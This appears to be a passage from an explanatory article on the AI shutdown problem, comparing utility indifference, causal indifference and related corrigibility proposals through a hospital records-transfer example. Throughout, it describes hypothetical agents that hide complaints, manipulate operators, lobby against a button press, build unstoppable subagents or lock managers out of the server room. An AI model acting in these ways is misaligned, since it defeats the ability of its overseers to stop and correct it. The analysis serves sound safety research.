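Another commenter there doubted that anyone can separate influence from good service. For example, an AI that makes money for its owner might persuade the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. That could be honest work or a bribe to keep the AI running. One reply was to look inside the AI for signs that it had counted the effect on the button as an advantage. The first commenter answered that a revolutionary can end up in power without consciously seeking it, so motives may not settle the matter.

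Weak indifference has a drawback too. Thorstad describes an argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid. The argument is bad because paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad uses it against agents trained not to care how long they run, but weak indifference has the same structure. An agent that satisfied it would not spend 3 on explaining the new system to the nurses if the only benefit were to prevent a mistaken stop, even though the hospital would probably want that explanation. A designer who chooses weak indifference gives up such honest influence in order to rule out hidden folders as well.

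### Narrowing the shutdown problem

Thorstad changes the problem so that the agent has to obey shutdown requests, and avoid preventing them, only in specified circumstances. For arguments about existential risk, those are the circumstances in which its actions would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In other circumstances, it only has to pursue its goals competently.

Narrowing the requirements in this way is reasonable for Thorstad's purpose, which is to test whether the theorems support fears of extinction. It is less useful to the hospital. An agent that hid complaints to finish a records transfer would still meet the narrower requirements, because a failed transfer threatens nobody's survival outside the wards. The restriction also depends on circumstances that the agent may misjudge, since an agent whose U_N is wrong in a way that leads to disaster may not foresee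 it.

Thorstad's main argument against applying the First Theorem is that an agent can have conditional preferences. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing may be harmful.

A conditional preference governs what the agent does after a shutdown request, but it doesn't stop the agent from preventing the request. The hospital's agent does this by hiding complaints. A commenter on Audere's post described the same problem in an agent that wants to shut down whenever its users want it to, but would otherwise rather continue. Such an agent has a reason to influence what its users want, which it can do by being helpful or by letting them believe that it is.

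An agent that is uncertain about its own goals could have a reason to let the complaints through. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to a person who may switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, and the person's decisions are informative, it does better by leaving the decision to them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the robot always defers to a fully rational person. When the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what they want.

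A wrong starting belief can undo this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's finding that an agent can still resist correction if it begins with mistaken beliefs about people's rationality or values. If the hospital's agent is certain that the managers worry only about the budget, it will learn nothing about allergies from their message. No one has yet published a reply to Thorstad's paper, but this is one place where its argument needs support, since Thorstad assumes that the agent will read a request correctly.

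### Allowing the agent to encourage a stop

Thorstad's version of the problem also allows an agent to encourage a stop, but dropping that ban does not make the other conditions easy to combine. Suppose a designer keeps sane pure bets and applies weak indifference only to actions that make a press *less* likely. This breaks the circle but leaves three of its preferences. The agent prefers Staged looking dangerous to Quick looking dangerous, Quick looking dangerous to Quick looking safe, and Quick looking safe to Staged looking safe. By transitivity, it prefers Staged looking dangerous, worth 2, to Staged looking safe, worth 94. It would give up 3 in value for a garbled report that gets a well-prepared transfer stopped. Thorstad doesn't propose this combination, but it shows that an agent allowed to encourage a stop can end up with a reason to provoke one.

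In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) goes further and considers making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would sit behind two barriers, with a simple shutdown button between them. The inner barrier would be weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could get through it. For example, the designers could set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, so an AI that gained free access to the internet would visit the site. A weaker AI could not reach the button and would work on its second goal, the task people want done.

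This design uses the AI's stake in whether its shutdown button is pressed as a safety device, but Conitzer acknowledges several risks. The AI might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make sure that nothing can prevent the shutdown. People might respond to a shutdown by restarting the AI behind a stronger barrier. They might also come to depend on an AI that eventually reaches the button. For example, a hospital might rely on an agent to run its records, and the agent might manage to stop itself on a busy night. Conitzer wants the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", but the two can conflict, because an agent that is halfway through moving records needs time to leave them in order.

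### Giving up other assumptions

Benavoli and colleagues keep the ban on influencing whether the shutdown button is pressed, and give up the assumption that enough of one good can always outweigh another. Their design ranks options first by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and uses task value only to break ties. If managers tell an agent that is moving records to stop, it stops, however many more records it could move by continuing.

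This kind of priority addresses Thornley's worry about an aversion that is too weak. But if the agent obeys "stop" and "carry on" equally well, it chooses between the two situations by task value, and may still prefer the one in which nobody says "stop". An agent with an absolute priority would also give up any amount of work for a slightly better chance of obeying.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, weakens sane pure bets instead. It scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected any update, including a shutdown. In simple navigation puzzles and in language models writing code, agents trained this way accepted shutdowns and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. The hospital's agent would lose its motive to hide complaints, since a press could no longer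 lower its score. But it would also choose Quick, because the damage from a half-finished transfer would not lower that plan's score.

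## Compensating the agent for being stopped

The bonus in the hospital example failed because a single amount had to suit three plans that needed 160, 100 and 50. Soares and colleagues instead calculate a separate amount for each first action. An agent that chose Quick gets 160 if somebody stops it, and an agent that chose Staged gets 100. They adapted this method, *utility indifference*, from Armstrong's proposal about the detonator.

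### The formula

The agent still pursues U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, but its utility after a press now includes a *compensation term*, f(a1):

- no press: U = U_N(a1, o, a2)
- press: U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1)

The term is the difference between two expectations:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

E[U_N | no press; a1] is the normal utility the agent expects after doing a1, averaged over the cases in which nobody presses. This bonus gives the agent what it would have got without the press, so it has no reason to prevent one. To remove any reason to cause a press, the term after the minus sign subtracts whatever the agent expects to get from U_S after one.

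| Plan | Value if finished | Value if stopped | Compensation term | Agent's utility in either case | Expected value without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | −60 | 160 | 100 | 68 |
| Staged | 95 | −5 | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| Small batches | 60 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Quick with Block | 97 | −63 | 160 | 97 | 95.4 |

The last column uses the default press probability of 0.2, or 0.01 with Block.

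To calculate f(a1), a designer first works out from U_S alone what the agent will do after a press. The agent actually chooses that action using U, which contains f(a1), but f(a1) is the same whatever the agent does next, and adding the same number to every option does not change which option is best. Suppose somebody stops Quick halfway, and the agent can either reopen what is left of the old system, worth −60, or leave it locked, worth −80. Adding 160 makes the options worth 100 and 80, so the agent still reopens the system. The same argument proves Theorem 3 of Soares and colleagues, which says that once the agent observes a press, it acts like an agent that maximises U_S. This meets the first of the five requirements. In a task with more steps, the agent needs a separate bonus and penalty for every sequence of actions and observations so far.

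Armstrong had used the same two parts in 2010. The original version sorts possible worlds into groups that share a history up to some chance event, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives. Within each group, it adjusts the utility of the worlds with an explosion so that their average utility equals that of the worlds without one. Armstrong recommended an event whose probability cannot change, partly because the calculation requires dividing zero by zero if the AI discovers that one of the outcomes is impossible. But the probability that a manager will stop a transfer can change, because it depends on how the transfer is going and on what the agent does.

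### Why the agent pays nothing to change the chance of a press

According to Theorem 4, the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher E[U_N | no press; a1]. The proof is short:

1. If nobody presses, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | no press; a1] by definition.
2. If somebody presses, its expected utility is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1). The penalty in f(a1) cancels the first term, which leaves E[U_N | no press; a1] again.
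3. The agent's overall expected utility is an average of these two numbers, weighted by the chance of each case. The numbers are equal, so the weights make no difference.

The agent therefore gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, and it will not give up even a little normal utility to do so. In the hospital, it chooses neither Block nor an ordinary garbled report, because either would lower its score from 100 to 97.

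This protection disappears if interference helps with the task. If moving the complaints to another folder freed enough storage to add 1 to the value of the transfer, Quick with Block would score 101 and the agent would choose it. The agent would still be indifferent to whether the press happens, but the managers wouldn't see the complaints.

### Planning as if nobody will press

Theorem 4 also explains why the agent does not prepare for a press. Its ranking of plans depends on neither the probability of a press nor a plan's value after one. The agent may predict the press perfectly well, but the compensation makes that prediction irrelevant to its choice. By Theorem 5, it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button. In the hospital it picks Quick, which scores 100 against 95 for Staged, even at a press probability of 0.9, where Quick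 is 49 worse than Staged in expectation.

Theorem 6 shows that the loss has no limit. Suppose one action is better than another by ε if nobody presses the button, and worse by δ if somebody does. The agent prefers the first action no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent starting a construction project. The agent will write the software that controls the heavy machinery, and it could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button. Adding this feature would take a little time and computing power, which lowers U_N slightly, so the agent leaves it out, even if U_S heavily penalises machines that keep running after a press.

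A penalty in U_S has no effect because the compensation term cancels it. When the hospital agent switches from Staged to Quick, its value after a stop falls by 55, from −5 to −60, but its compensation rises by 60, from 100 to 160. The agent therefore counts Quick as 5 better even if the managers stop it and the wards lose their allergy records. Lowering the stopped value of Quick by another million would add a million to the compensation.

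The agent in the machinery example violates the fourth requirement, which says that subagents must also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with the fifth. A true U_N maximiser would save the programming time too, so an agent that must act exactly like one before the shutdown button is pressed cannot devote any resources to staying easy to stop. The researchers leave open how much it should devote. Requiring it to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" would not work, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

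This design satisfies weak indifference but violates sane pure bets, as *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* defines them. It takes the worse side of the bet when offered Quick or Staged at a press probability of 0.2. Audere's proof applies to every design that equalises expected utility with and without a press, so changing the formula for f(a1) cannot remove the fault while that equality holds.

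### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues use a coin example to show that the agent may influence the press even when Theorem 4 holds. The agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or first build a tiny mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, nobody presses the button, and its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the arm presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the compensation term gives the agent that same 10 on tails. The agent therefore builds the arm, which scores 10 against 5 for watching, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

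Soares and colleagues call this *managing the news*, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. It happens because the formula conditions on there being no press. The conditional expectation is

E[U_N | no press] = Σ P(outcome and no press) · U_N(outcome) / P(no press).

The arm presses the button if the coin lands tails, so tails drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, leaving 0.5 × 10 / 0.5 = 10. Learning that the button has not been pressed would now be excellent evidence that the coin landed heads, and the agent scores its plan as if it already had that evidence. Lewis made a similar complaint in 1981 about evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the news of having taken it would be.

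The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose the new system is equally likely to be fast or slow. Finishing Quick is worth 120 if it is fast and 80 if it is slow, so the average is still 100. A stopped transfer is still worth −60. At the outset, the agent can schedule a garbled progress report to go out only if the system turns out slow. Sending it lowers the payoff by 3 and raises the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.99. Almost all the cases without a press are now fast ones, so the plan scores about 119.5. Sending the report in every case would score only 97. The scheduled report lowers Quick's expected value to the hospital from 68 to about 11, because the managers now stop a half-finished transfer about 60 per cent of the time.

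The agent can also have a reason to prevent a press. If an arm were set to press the button on heads, the agent would remove it, because with that arm "no press" would imply tails. If the managers tended to stop fast transfers because staff could not keep up with the checks, the agent would have a reason to hide its speed. Soares and colleagues describe worse cases. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever something turns out less than ideal, so that people stop it in those cases. It might take wild gambles, since it can arrange for a press to follow every outcome but the best one. If people were likely to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have an incentive to change those people.

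Weak indifference does not rule any of this out, because Audere defined it with the same conditional expectations. Given no press, building the arm scores 10 and watching scores 5. If building the arm also scored slightly higher than watching given a press, weak indifference would *require* the agent to build it.

Soares and colleagues thought that reasoning about counterfactuals instead of conditioning might fix the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* also noted that a causal version of utility indifference avoids it. If the agent considers do(no press), it learns nothing about the coin from the arm. Soares and colleagues thought the failure to prepare was harder to fix because the balancing itself causes it. The agent expects compensation for whatever its choices destroy in the event of a shutdown.

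### When compensation would be enough

An agent with no incentive to influence the press may still be hard for people to control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what else has to be true. In their model, the agent makes a first decision, a person asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. The system, including any subagents, then shuts down or keeps running. Three properties matter:

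- *Obedience*: the system is certain to shut down under do(request), that is, if a request were imposed from outside.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would do better with the system off than with it running. They may ask more often than that.
- *Caution*: if the system were shut down, the person's expected utility would be at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

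Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. They prove that such an agent gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. The definition concerns the agent's behavior and its consequences, so a tester does not have to know the agent's reasons.

Vigilance and obedience are not enough without caution, because an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The hospital's Quick plan has this effect even if the agent doesn't intend it. Suppose the managers learn halfway through that finishing the transfer will leave the hospital at −40. Stopping would leave it at −60, so vigilant managers would let the transfer continue. The agent would have obeyed an order to stop, but the managers have no good reason to give one. Staged also fails the test of caution, because stopping it would leave the hospital at −5. Only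 Small batches passes. However, the neutral level is a choice, and a hospital that could tolerate running two systems for a while might set it 5 lower. Staged would then pass.

In Proposition 16, Carey and Everitt list four conditions under which utility indifference is good enough:

1. If the agent's first decision maximises its expected normal reward given no shutdown request, the person remains vigilant.
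2. After any such decision, the agent can still obey the requests it receives.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the person asks for a shutdown and some chance that they do not.
4. Whatever the agent does, a shutdown leaves the person's expected utility at zero or above.

If all four hold, and the penalty for continuing after a request is large enough, utility indifference produces a *weakly* shutdown instructable agent. "Weakly" means the agent obeys every request that has a chance of occurring, but might not obey one imposed from outside.

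The fourth condition in effect assumes caution. The proof takes caution directly from that condition and vigilance from the first, so the method has to supply only obedience. Even for obedience, the second condition assumes that the first decision has not already made obeying impossible. The proposition therefore covers only settings where no plan does serious damage if stopped. In the hospital, Quick breaks the fourth condition. If it didn't, the managers would have little need for Staged. The shutdown utility in the proposition would not help either, because it penalises the agent only for failing to stop and does not depend on the state of the records when the agent stops.

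Carey and Everitt say that a utility-indifferent agent does not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build subagents that ignore one. In an appendix, they give an example in which the method breaks the first condition. An AI system can manipulate its operator, who is equally likely to want it on or off. The operator asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one, unless the system manipulates them, in which case they sometimes fail to ask. The system's normal reward is higher if it manipulates, so a utility-indifferent system does so, and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. When the operator wants a shutdown but fails to ask for it, their utility is −4. Their average utility over all cases is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut down.

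The system in this example manipulates the operator to get the extra reward, not to avoid a shutdown, and the missing request is a side effect. The hospital agent that moves complaints to free up storage is a similar case. Compensation prevents neither behavior, because it removes only the motive that comes from the button press itself. Carey and Everitt find that replacing conditioning with do() produces the same policy in this example, so that does not help either.

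### Holtman's version for agents that can change themselves

The three-step model cannot represent an agent that rewrites its own goals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extends the method to an agent that acts over many steps and whose reward function is part of the world, so the agent or anyone else might alter it.

Holtman's test case is a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 before people press a "stop petrol cars" button and loses 2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent can also build nine cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. An agent without compensation lobbies to delay the press whenever lobbying has any effect. With Holtman's compensation term, the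 agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones, however effective its lobbying would be.

The term is calculated at the moment of the press, from the state of the world at that point:

(value of continuing under the normal goal) − (value of continuing under the shutdown goal).

Looking forward from the press avoids some of the problems with conditioning. Holtman also simulated the 2015 formula, which goes back one step and uses what the agent would have expected given no press. When that agent could foresee the press with certainty, it had to condition on an impossible event, which caused the division by zero that Armstrong had warned about. The simulator set the undefined value to zero, and the agent lobbied.

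Holtman then gave the agents a gamble like the coin toss. The agent makes twenty cars if it wins, but if it loses, it makes none and a small arm presses the button. The agent with the 2015 formula took the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent ignored the arm and took the gamble only when the odds were even or better. It can therefore still cause a press by taking such a gamble and losing. Holtman's remedy is to make such arms take a lot of resources to build, so that the agent takes the same gamble without one.

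The same limitation appears when the agent can press or disable the button directly. In the simulation, the agent left the button alone if interfering reduced production by 1 per cent, and interfered if doing so raised production by 1 per cent. If production stayed the same, it was indifferent between carrying on, pressing the button and disabling it. A note in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* explains that it would be impractical to have the agent consult people whenever it is indifferent. An agent with exact compensation is always indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, so it would have to ask at every point where it could be shut down.

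### Successors

Holtman's main addition concerns successors, including later versions of the agent itself. Armstrong thought a self-improving AI would probably keep its indifference, but he could not guarantee it. Holtman proves that the agent has an incentive to keep its shutdown goal intact as long as there is some chance that the button will be pressed.

In the hospital example, suppose the agent has chosen Staged and could hand over to a successor that handles a stop badly, leaving the hospital at −40 instead of −5. The 2015 formula subtracts what the actual successor will achieve, so the compensation rises from 100 to 135 and the agent is indifferent to the handover. Holtman's term subtracts what a faithful successor would achieve from the same state, so the compensation stays at 100. A stop with the bad successor is then worth 60 to the agent instead of 95, and at a press probability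 of 0.2 the handover would reduce its expected utility by 7.

But this protects only the goal. If the agent chooses Quick, even a faithful successor can get at most −60 after a stop, so the compensation rises to 160 and the agent still prefers Quick.

An agent can also exploit the imagined successor. Holtman found that the agent could gain by building a device that detects a successor with only the shutdown goal and sabotages its production. No such successor exists, so the device never activates. But in the agent's calculation the imagined successor now does badly, which lowers the amount subtracted and raises the compensation. The simulated agent built the device whenever it could, then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the extra compensation sooner. Holtman's revised term prevents this by using an imagined successor whose stored reward function is identical to the real agent's, so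 the device has nothing to detect.

A large enough offer can overcome the agent's incentive to keep its goal intact. When offered extra petrol cars in exchange for deleting its compensation term, the simulated agent turned down four cars and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it took an offer of about 5,000 cars to get the agent to accept. Holtman warns that a penalty set too high would lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely dangers such as meteorites, and would make it easy to extort with threats.

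### Whether Holtman's agent prepares

Compensation alone does not make the agent plan for being stopped. In one simulation, the agent gave up its sixth step's production to build a line that would double its output of petrol cars, even though it knew the press was about to come. It never used the line. In another, it passed up an improvement that would have doubled the output of the electric line, which it was about to depend on, because making ten petrol cars before the press earned just as much. It invested only when the new line would also have beaten petrol production under the normal goal.

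The agent also failed to protect equipment that it would need after a press. A process was going to disable electric production at the tenth step, and the agent could prevent this by building one fewer car at the third step. It did not, and it produced nothing after the tenth step.

Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever sensors and actuators it needs for its shutdown behaviour to be minimally successful. To meet it, Holtman includes in the normal reward a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer achieve a minimum value from the current state. With this penalty, the simulated agent gave up the one car and kept electric production going. Before a press, the penalty applies directly. After a press, it counts only through the compensation, which depends on an imagined continuation under the normal goal. The penalty's contribution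 does not depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

The penalty also helps with subagents, though only those whose work the shutdown goal measures. When choosing between two equally expensive subagents to run a second line of petrol cars, an agent with compensation alone was indifferent to whether the subagent could be stopped. With the penalty added, the agent built the stoppable one. But a subagent that makes only petrol engines never triggers the penalty, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to keep such subagents under control anyway, in case the agents' own plans change, but does not prove it.

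Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the compensation, so that it would still care somewhat about the state after a button press. The agent then avoided the unstoppable subagent but began to lobby a little. This compromise works badly in the hospital example. With 90 per cent compensation and a press probability of 0.2, Quick is worth 96.8, Staged 93.0 and Quick with Block about 96.84, so the agent blocks the button and still doesn't prepare. Without Block, it would choose Staged only if the compensation fell below about 58 per cent, and at that level its reason to block would be much stronger.

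The minimum value works better than compensation alone. Suppose the hospital sets it at −10, so that any plan worth less than that after a stop incurs the penalty. Quick falls below the minimum, so the agent chooses Staged, which scores 95. Staged with Block also meets the minimum, since it is worth −8 after a stop, but it scores only 92, so the agent does not block. This agent still gives up sane pure bets, because it chooses Staged whether a press is nearly impossible or nearly certain. But it risks a much smaller loss than the agent with compensation alone, which always chooses Quick. The result depends on the minimum the designer sets. At −60 the agent goes back to Quick, and at zero it moves the records in small batches, however unlikely a stop is.

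## Supposing the button's state instead of predicting it

An agent that is fully compensated for a button press has no reason to prepare for one, because the compensation cancels any loss the press would cause. In 2016 Jessica Taylor described a design in which the agent still counts that loss but treats the press as independent of its actions. The agent supposes in one case that something beyond its control holds the button up, and in the other that something beyond its control pushes it down. It plans for both cases, giving each a fixed weight. Carey and Everitt call this method *causal indifference*.

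### The three-sided die

Taylor imagines a hidden three-sided die and a single moment at which anyone can press the button. ε stands for a very small probability.

- With probability ε, the die lands on *a*, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up, however hard anyone pushes.
- With probability ε, it lands on *b*, and a hidden mechanism pushes the button down, even if nobody touches it.
- Otherwise it lands on the blank side, and the button works normally.

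The agent can see whether the button goes down but not how the die landed. Its utility is q · U_N if the die lands on *a*, (1 − q) · U_S if it lands on *b*, and zero if it lands on the blank side. The designer chooses q, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's expected utility is therefore

ε · (q · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(press)]).

The do() terms appear because the die is independent of everything else. Learning that the die landed on *a* gives no information about the work, so it has the same effect as supposing that someone is holding the button up from outside. Since ε multiplies every plan's score equally, it doesn't affect which plan is best. The *press weight*, the share of the objective assigned to the case of being stopped, is 1 − q.

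The agent has no reason to push the button or guard it. If the die lands on *a* or *b*, doing so has no effect on the button, and if it lands on the blank side, the agent gets zero whatever it does. But the agent still obeys a real press. When it sees the button go down, it can rule out *a*. The die probably landed on the blank side and a person pressed the button, but the agent's choices affect its payoff only if the die landed on *b*. It therefore acts as if the die landed on *b*, and maximises U_S.

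In the hospital, a press weight of 0.2 means that q is 0.8.

| Plan | Value under do(no press) | Value under do(press) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | −60 | 68 |
| Staged | 95 | −5 | 75 |
| Small batches | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Quick with Block | 97 | −63 | 65 |
| Staged with Block | 92 | −8 | 72 |

The agent chooses Staged and leaves the complaints alone. The ordinary planner preferred Quick with Block, at 95.4, because hiding the complaints cut the chance of a press to 0.01. Here the press weight stays at 0.2 whatever the agent does, so Block only lowers its score by 3. A garbled report that provokes a press also lowers its score by 3.

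The level of U_S, which was a problem for a fixed bonus, no longer affects the ranking of plans, because adding K to every "stopped" value adds 0.2K to every plan's score. The scale of U_S does affect the ranking, because doubling all its values has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to U_N.

### Choosing the press weight

| q | Press weight | Quick | Staged | Small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
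| 0.99 | 0.01 | 98.4 | 94 | 59.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 68 | 75 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −28 | 15 | 20 |

If q is close to 1, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, much as it does with full compensation, and chooses Quick. It chooses Staged if q is between 0.3 and about 0.92, and Small batches if q is below 0.3.

The weight doesn't have to match the real chance of a press, and the agent does worse when the two are far apart. If the real chance is 0.01, an agent with a press weight of 0.2 loses 4.4 in expectation by choosing Staged instead of Quick. If the real chance is 0.9, it loses 10 by not choosing Small batches. The agent violates sane pure bets, but its losses among these three plans are modest. In some later objectives, the weight depends on what the agent will actually do.

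Taylor predicted that with q at one half, the agent would put off important decisions until after the moment when the button can go down, because it would then know which utility function to pursue. Suppose the managers meet on Wednesday to decide whether to continue the transfer. The agent could spend Monday and Tuesday checking records for errors, and lock the old system only after the meeting. If that plan were worth 92 with the transfer going ahead and 10 without it, it would score 75.6, slightly more than Staged.

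The managers would probably welcome the delay, but Taylor also predicts that the agent would gather resources in the meantime, which they might like less. Extra storage, passwords and accounts are useful both for finishing a transfer and for winding one down, and nothing in the objective discourages the agent from collecting them.

The agent also has a reason to keep its helpers stoppable. Suppose it schedules a midnight job to delete old entries, and could add a check that cancels the job if the agent has stopped. If the check lowers utility by 1 in either case and prevents a loss of 30 after a stop, it is worth 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. An agent with full compensation would count only the loss of 1 and leave the check out.

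Carey and Everitt prove such a result in Proposition 17. Utility indifference produced an obedient agent only if every first decision that was best for the normal task left the agent able to obey. With causal indifference, it is enough that an obedient policy exists, because the agent will look for one. The agent also obeys requests imposed from outside, not just those it expects. The proposition still assumes that the agent's best policy keeps people vigilant and does no serious damage if stopped.

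The proof uses the same shutdown utility as the proof for utility indifference, so the hospital's agent would make sure it could stop and then choose Quick. It would choose Staged only if U_S counted the missing allergy records.

### What intervening fixes

Even with a fixed weight, an agent that *conditions* on the button's state can have a motive for managing the news, as the agent in Arbital's asteroid example did. Intervening on the button's state removes that motive. With a press weight of 0.2 and ordinary conditioning, scheduling the garbled report to be sent only if the new system turns out slow raises Quick's score from 68 to about 83, because "no press" then implies a fast system. Under do(no press), the system is as likely to be slow as before, and scheduling the report lowers the score to 66.5, so the agent doesn't schedule it.

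Supposing the button's state also removes the division by zero that made one of Holtman's simulated agents lobby, because an agent can suppose that something holds the button up even when a press is certain.

As with compensation, the agent still has a reason to interfere when doing so helps with the task, such as moving the complaints to free up storage. Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

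### Replacing the die with real checks

A designer can sometimes use a real random event instead of an imaginary die. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people it takes for adults, and later it works at the bar. Half the customers are under age, and a customer looks the right age two times in three. The robot can ask for identification, but doing so lowers its reward by 1. Staff check a random 1 per cent of the customers, correct any wrong wristband and lower the robot's reward by 1 for the mistake.

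The robot also earns 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband, and loses 1 for each drink it serves to somebody without one. It gives everybody a wristband, because each wristband leads to a sale and a mistake at the door has only a small chance of being penalized.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to count only drinks served to customers whom the staff have checked. The robot earns 1 if such a customer had valid identification and loses 1 if not. It can't influence whom the staff check or how old the customer is, so handing out extra wristbands no longer increases its bar earnings. But it usually can't tell which customers the staff have checked, so it has to treat all of them as if they might count. It ends up giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

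The staff's checks serve the same purpose as the die. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if no policy the agent follows can change its expected probability. They use two such events in place of the one that people want to control. One can happen only if the agent could not have prevented the original event, and the other only if the agent could not have caused it.

A venue loses little by checking a few customers at random, but a hospital that built Taylor's mechanisms would have a transfer that sometimes stopped for no reason and, more seriously, a stop button that sometimes didn't work. The designer could avoid this by leaving the die imaginary, but the agent would then plan for cases that never happen.

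### Bad bets

On *a* and *b*, what people want has no effect on whether the button goes down, while on the blank side it usually determines whether it does. Taylor pointed out that a party with more realistic beliefs could exploit an agent that plans only for *a* and *b*.

Suppose a software supplier offers the hospital's agent a side contract. If the transfer stops without an order from the managers, the hospital gets a credit worth 10. If it stops on their orders, the hospital pays a charge worth 30. The agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the managers will order a stop. Under do(press), the transfer stops whether or not they order it, so the agent values the contract at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and signs. In reality, the transfer almost never stops without an order, so the hospital will almost never get the credit but still has a 0.2 chance of paying the charge, an expected loss of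 about 6.

Someone who knows the design could exploit the agent while giving up even less, by promising it a large reward if the managers order a stop and the button stays up. This almost never happens, so the promise would almost never have to be kept. But under do(no press), the agent calculates as if it happens in a fifth of cases. It would therefore give up 1 for a promised 10, which it values at 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6.

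The same false assumption can lead to poor preparation even if nobody tries to exploit the agent, since under do(press) it sees less reason to keep an untouched copy of the old data. It also ignores signs that a press is coming. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post whose author independently reinvented the design, describes an agent that ignores a hand moving towards its button and switches off only when the button goes down. This agent also has no strong reason to avoid a press, so if somebody leaves the button on the floor, it won't take care to avoid stepping on it.

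More generally, according to Arbital, an agent that cannot account for the real connection between the button and everything else might assign the actual world a probability of almost zero.

### When the button fails

Taylor credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with pointing out a more dangerous problem. If people press a button and nothing happens, they will try something else, which in Taylor's example is bombs. The agent plans for this failure, since on *a* the button stays up even when people push it. Bombs would interfere with its work, so it has a reason to stop people from using them, perhaps by psychological manipulation.

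Suppose that the hospital managers will cut the power to the server if they order a stop and the transfer carries on, and that a power cut does as much damage as an ordinary stop. If the chance of such an order is 0.2, Staged is worth only 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × (−5) = 75 under do(no press), and its overall score falls from 75 to 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × (−5) = 59. If the agent can change the code on the server-room door for a loss of 3 points, the overall score rises to 72. The agent therefore locks the managers out in case their order doesn't get through.

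The agent also has a reason to hide complaints again. If Block lowers the chance that the managers want a stop to 0.01, the managers will rarely go to the server room, and Staged with Block scores 71.2. The agent left the complaints alone in the earlier table only because the managers had no other way to stop the transfer. Most organisations have another way, such as cutting the power or revoking the agent's passwords, and they need it most when the ordinary method fails.

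The managers could promise not to cut the power if the button fails. Taylor thought this kind of solution was brittle and unrealistic. Taylor attributed both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all the cases that actually occur, and was unsure whether any version of the method could avoid this.

### One subagent for each possible press

Taylor's objective adds two scores together. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell instead give each score to a separate subagent within the AI. One subagent maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(press)]. Either subagent can veto any action, and the AI then takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

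The subagents can bargain and make binding contracts. Each plans as if the button will certainly end up in the state it supposes, so each is willing to promise the other full control in the opposite case. Once the AI sees the button's state, the subagent that was right takes over. Until then, the AI can do only what both subagents consider at least as good as the default. For example, the shutdown subagent would probably veto building a machine that pursued U_N forever.

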